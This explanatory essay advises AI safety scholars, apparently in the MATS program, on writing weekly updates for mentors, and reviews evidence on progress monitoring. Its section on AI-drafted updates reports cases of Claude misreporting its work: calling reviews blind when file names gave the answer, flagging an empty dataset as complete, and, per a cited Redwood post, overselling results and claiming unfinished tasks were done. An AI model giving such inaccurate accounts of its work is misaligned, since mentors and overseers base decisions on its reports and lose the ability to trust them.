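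A commenter on the same post says crummy slides are fine and warns against spending an hour to save the audience five minutes. At the rough hourly values from the MATS survey, an hour of a scholar's time is just about worth spending if it saves three mentors five minutes each, but not if it saves only one mentor five minutes.

The commenter and Chua disagree less than they seem to. The commenter thinks slides should serve the person making them, and Chua's did, because they helped him notice a missing control. He could have done that research just as well with ugly slides. He may not have needed slides at all, since a rough chart and a few sentences might have exposed the same gap in an hour.

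It makes sense to draw the rough chart first, a day or two before the meeting, so that the scholar can run any missing control overnight. A scholar who starts the slides the evening before will notice the missing control too late to fix it.

Scholars are polishing too much when they keep changing the slides without learning anything more from them. Another sign is that no experiment is running because they are busy with the slides. An hour, the most Perez suggests for preparing an agenda, is a reasonable limit once scholars have had some practice. The first few updates will probably take longer, as Chua's did.

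Perez gives clear communication a weight of 5 percent, compared with 70 percent for getting ideas to work quickly, but this is not a reason to skimp on updates, because he counts some kinds of communication under other criteria. Asking for help quickly when work is slow counts toward implementation speed. Proposing good next steps in a sensible order is part of driving the project's direction, and being open about problems is part of being easy to manage. The 5 percent is mostly for how easily people can understand a scholar's messages, plots and presentations.

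A later commenter on Perez's post doubts that speed still matters so much. The commenter argues that anyone with an AI agent can now run a batch of experiments quickly, and that the hard part is keeping the project on course and understanding the results. If so, the time a scholar spends explaining results is more valuable than it was when Perez wrote his list.

### Activity lists, missing results and late blockers

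Some updates list what the scholar did but not what they found. They are full of verbs like "ran", "cleaned" and "read", and give the mentor nothing to disagree with. Perez's criteria may encourage this because he wants a high volume of experiments, but he also wants scholars to have so many results that they must pick the ones that matter for the next decision.

The scholar can fix such an update by asking how each item changed what they believe. "Cleaned the dataset and ran three training jobs" might become "Ten times more data made no difference, so I now suspect the labels". Items that didn't change the scholar's beliefs can stay in the log.

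Mentors help decide who continues in the program and may speak to outside funders. Rocket and colleagues observe that this can discourage scholars from revealing problems. The Team Shard scholar thinks a good reference from a mentor is worth more to a newcomer than time spent on job applications. A scholar who wants that reference may be tempted to leave bad results out of the updates.

Omissions are easier to spot by comparing two updates than by reading one. For example, last week's plan had three experiments but this week's update covers only two, or the number of samples has changed without explanation. The simplest fix is to copy last week's next steps to the top of the new update and write an outcome beside each one, even if it is "failed" or "didn't get to it". Perez tells researchers to count every experiment as a win if they learned something from it. Scholars will find that easier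 to believe if their mentor reacts to a failed experiment with curiosity.

A second source of information also helps mentors. One mentor in the MATS survey liked getting updates from a research manager as a check for anything the scholar hadn't said directly. Another learned of small doubts and problems through the manager's weekly conversations, and would probably have noticed them much later or not at all otherwise.

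Scholars also lose time when they wait until the meeting to mention a blocker. If a scholar gets stuck on Monday and the mentor only hears about it on Thursday, the scholar has lost three days. Discussing the blocker also uses up meeting time, and meetings last only 30 minutes by default, according to a research manager's post, *What I like about MATS and research management*.

Student researchers elsewhere often wait too long to ask for help. *Agile Research Studios* (Zhang, Easterday and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which students wasted a lot of time before asking, and often asked only near the end of a project. It also mentions a survey of 123 students doing their own research projects, in which only 3 percent said that getting help would support their progress.

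A useful message about a blocker includes what the scholar has tried and what they will do if nobody answers. A scholar might write, "The large model has been running out of memory since this morning, even with the smallest batch. Has anyone got it working? If not, I'll switch to the small one at 3." A labmate may know the answer, and the scholar keeps working either way.

### Updates drafted by AI

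Many scholars now run experiments with an AI agent. Letting the agent write the update too is risky because it may misjudge the results. The Team Shard scholar used Anthropic's Claude for all their coding and recommends it for plots, but trusted it much less to judge results. If an evaluation succeeded on two out of four samples, Claude might dismiss the two failures as noise and conclude that all was well. With only four samples, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent.

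The scholar also asked Claude to set up blind reviews, in which other AI agents had to guess what behavior a dataset showed. Claude often put the name of the behavior in the file name it gave the reviewers, then reported that the review was blind. Another time it put a green check mark beside a dataset's count of 500 rows and reported less prominently that the rows contained no responses.

A mentor who read "a blind review confirmed that the data shows sycophancy" would have little reason to ask what the file was called. An error like this is more dangerous than an obvious one because the mentor may base the next week's plan on it.

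Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behavior in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). In his experience, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, played down problems, and claimed to have finished tasks when they clearly hadn't. Asking a second AI to review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes trusted the first AI's write-up and concluded that the work was fine. Reviewers also missed much more cheating when he didn't tell them what kind to look for.

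Greenblatt says that he gives AIs unusually hard tasks, where these problems are more common. He gave about a 70 percent chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year, though he was less sure about overselling. Newer models may well be better. He also suggests a simple check, which is to ask the model directly whether it followed the full instructions. When he did this, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

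John Hewitt, who leads a research group at Columbia University, has a stricter solution. His *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* requires a person to write the first draft of any text for papers, Slack updates and weekly one-to-one meetings. He uses AI agents throughout his own work and expects students to use them for coding. But he thinks, without giving data, that writing clarifies a person's understanding and that an AI draft anchors them too strongly even if they edit it heavily.

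Hewitt also requires students to be able to answer a reasonable first follow-up question about their work without consulting their AI assistant. For example, an agent might report that it found and fixed a bug in part of a model. A student who had fixed the bug personally could tell Hewitt whether it mattered, and he would know how far to trust earlier results. If the student says it was no big deal without knowing, Hewitt can't judge those results. The student is responsible for going back and understanding the bug.

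The follow-up rule can also help in deciding how many experiments to run at once. The Team Shard scholar once tried running four serious experiments in parallel with Claude's help, and all four had critical logical flaws because the scholar couldn't keep track of them well enough to supervise. The scholar settled on two at a time, plus some small pieces of analysis.

Hewitt's rule that people write the first draft may be too strict for a paper that many people will check. Greenblatt wrote his own post with more AI help than usual. Following the rule for a weekly update takes very little effort, since the scholar has only a few paragraphs to write. An agent can still make the chart and look up the settings. The scholar should look at some of the raw outputs, then tell the mentor in their own words what happened and how sure they are.

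### Evidence that updates help

Nobody seems to have tested whether written updates improve research in AI safety programs. The nearest evidence is the survey by Rocket and colleagues, in which the median mentor gained four productive hours, or 24 minutes a week. The average was 8.9 hours, so a few mentors must have gained far more than the rest. The total was 130 hours, which implies that only about 15 mentors answered.

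Those hours are the mentors' own guesses and cover everything the research managers did, not just their reports. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a manager passed on feedback from scholars. The survey can't separate the value of that conversation from the value of anything the manager wrote.

At the University of Maryland, the computer scientists Hicks and Foster held 15-minute status meetings three times a week, in which PhD students reported their progress, obstacles and next steps. In *Adapting Scrum to Managing a Research Group* (2010), they judge that the system made both faculty and students more efficient. However, they were assessing a system they had designed, and the students reported aloud rather than in writing.

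Zhang and colleagues describe a setting closer to that of MATS. One faculty member supervised 21 student researchers, most of them undergraduates, in less than 12 hours a week, or at most 34 minutes per student. The students planned their work in two-week cycles and kept written logs of their tasks and progress, which mentors could read. Over two years, 36 students led 18 projects and published nine papers and extended abstracts.

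That is an impressive record for undergraduates, but the study had no comparison group, and its first author was the faculty member who ran the program. The students also reviewed each other's plans and regularly helped each other, so it's unclear how much the logs contributed.

Better experiments have tested a broader question, whether people achieve more when they track their progress. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, combined 138 studies that randomly assigned people to a program that encouraged monitoring or to a control group. People in the programs might weigh themselves, count their steps or keep a food diary. On average, the programs improved results by 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.32 to 0.48), so the average person in a program did better than about 66 percent of the control group.

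The true effect may be smaller, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. When Harkin and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimate fell to 0.19, which puts the average participant ahead of about 58 percent of the control group. They think the adjustment goes too far because the studies differed so much. The estimate from the larger studies was 0.33.

Two comparisons seem relevant to weekly updates. Monitoring had an effect of 0.47 when people reported the results to someone and 0.19 when they kept them private. The effect was also larger when people wrote the information down (0.43) than when they didn't (0.29). However, these figures compare different studies, and the ones that required reporting may have differed in other ways.

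People also tended to improve whatever they monitored. Those who tracked a behavior, such as snacking, changed that behavior a lot (0.79), but the effect on outcomes such as weight was small and uncertain (0.14). If research works the same way, a scholar who reports how many experiments they ran each week may run more of them without learning more.

That condition is doubtful, because only one of the 138 studies concerned a goal unrelated to health, and 50 were about losing weight. A dieter knows the target and can measure progress on a scale, while a scholar may discover in week four that the target was wrong. The studies also measured how monitoring affects the person being monitored, whereas a mentor reads an update mainly to give better advice.

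Scholars who send no updates still have to account for their week in a meeting, so they already monitor their progress to some extent. In the meta-analysis, programs increased monitoring much less when the control group was already doing some. The extra benefit of written updates could therefore be well below 0.40.

MATS could test this by asking some fellows to send an update the day before each meeting and others not to. But even with all 120 fellows from the summer 2026 program, split evenly, the effect would have to be about half a standard deviation for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect of 0.19 standard deviations would take more than 850 fellows. A better test would have each fellow send updates in alternate weeks and ask the mentor to rate every meeting, so that each fellow and mentor's meetings with updates could be compared with their meetings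 without them.
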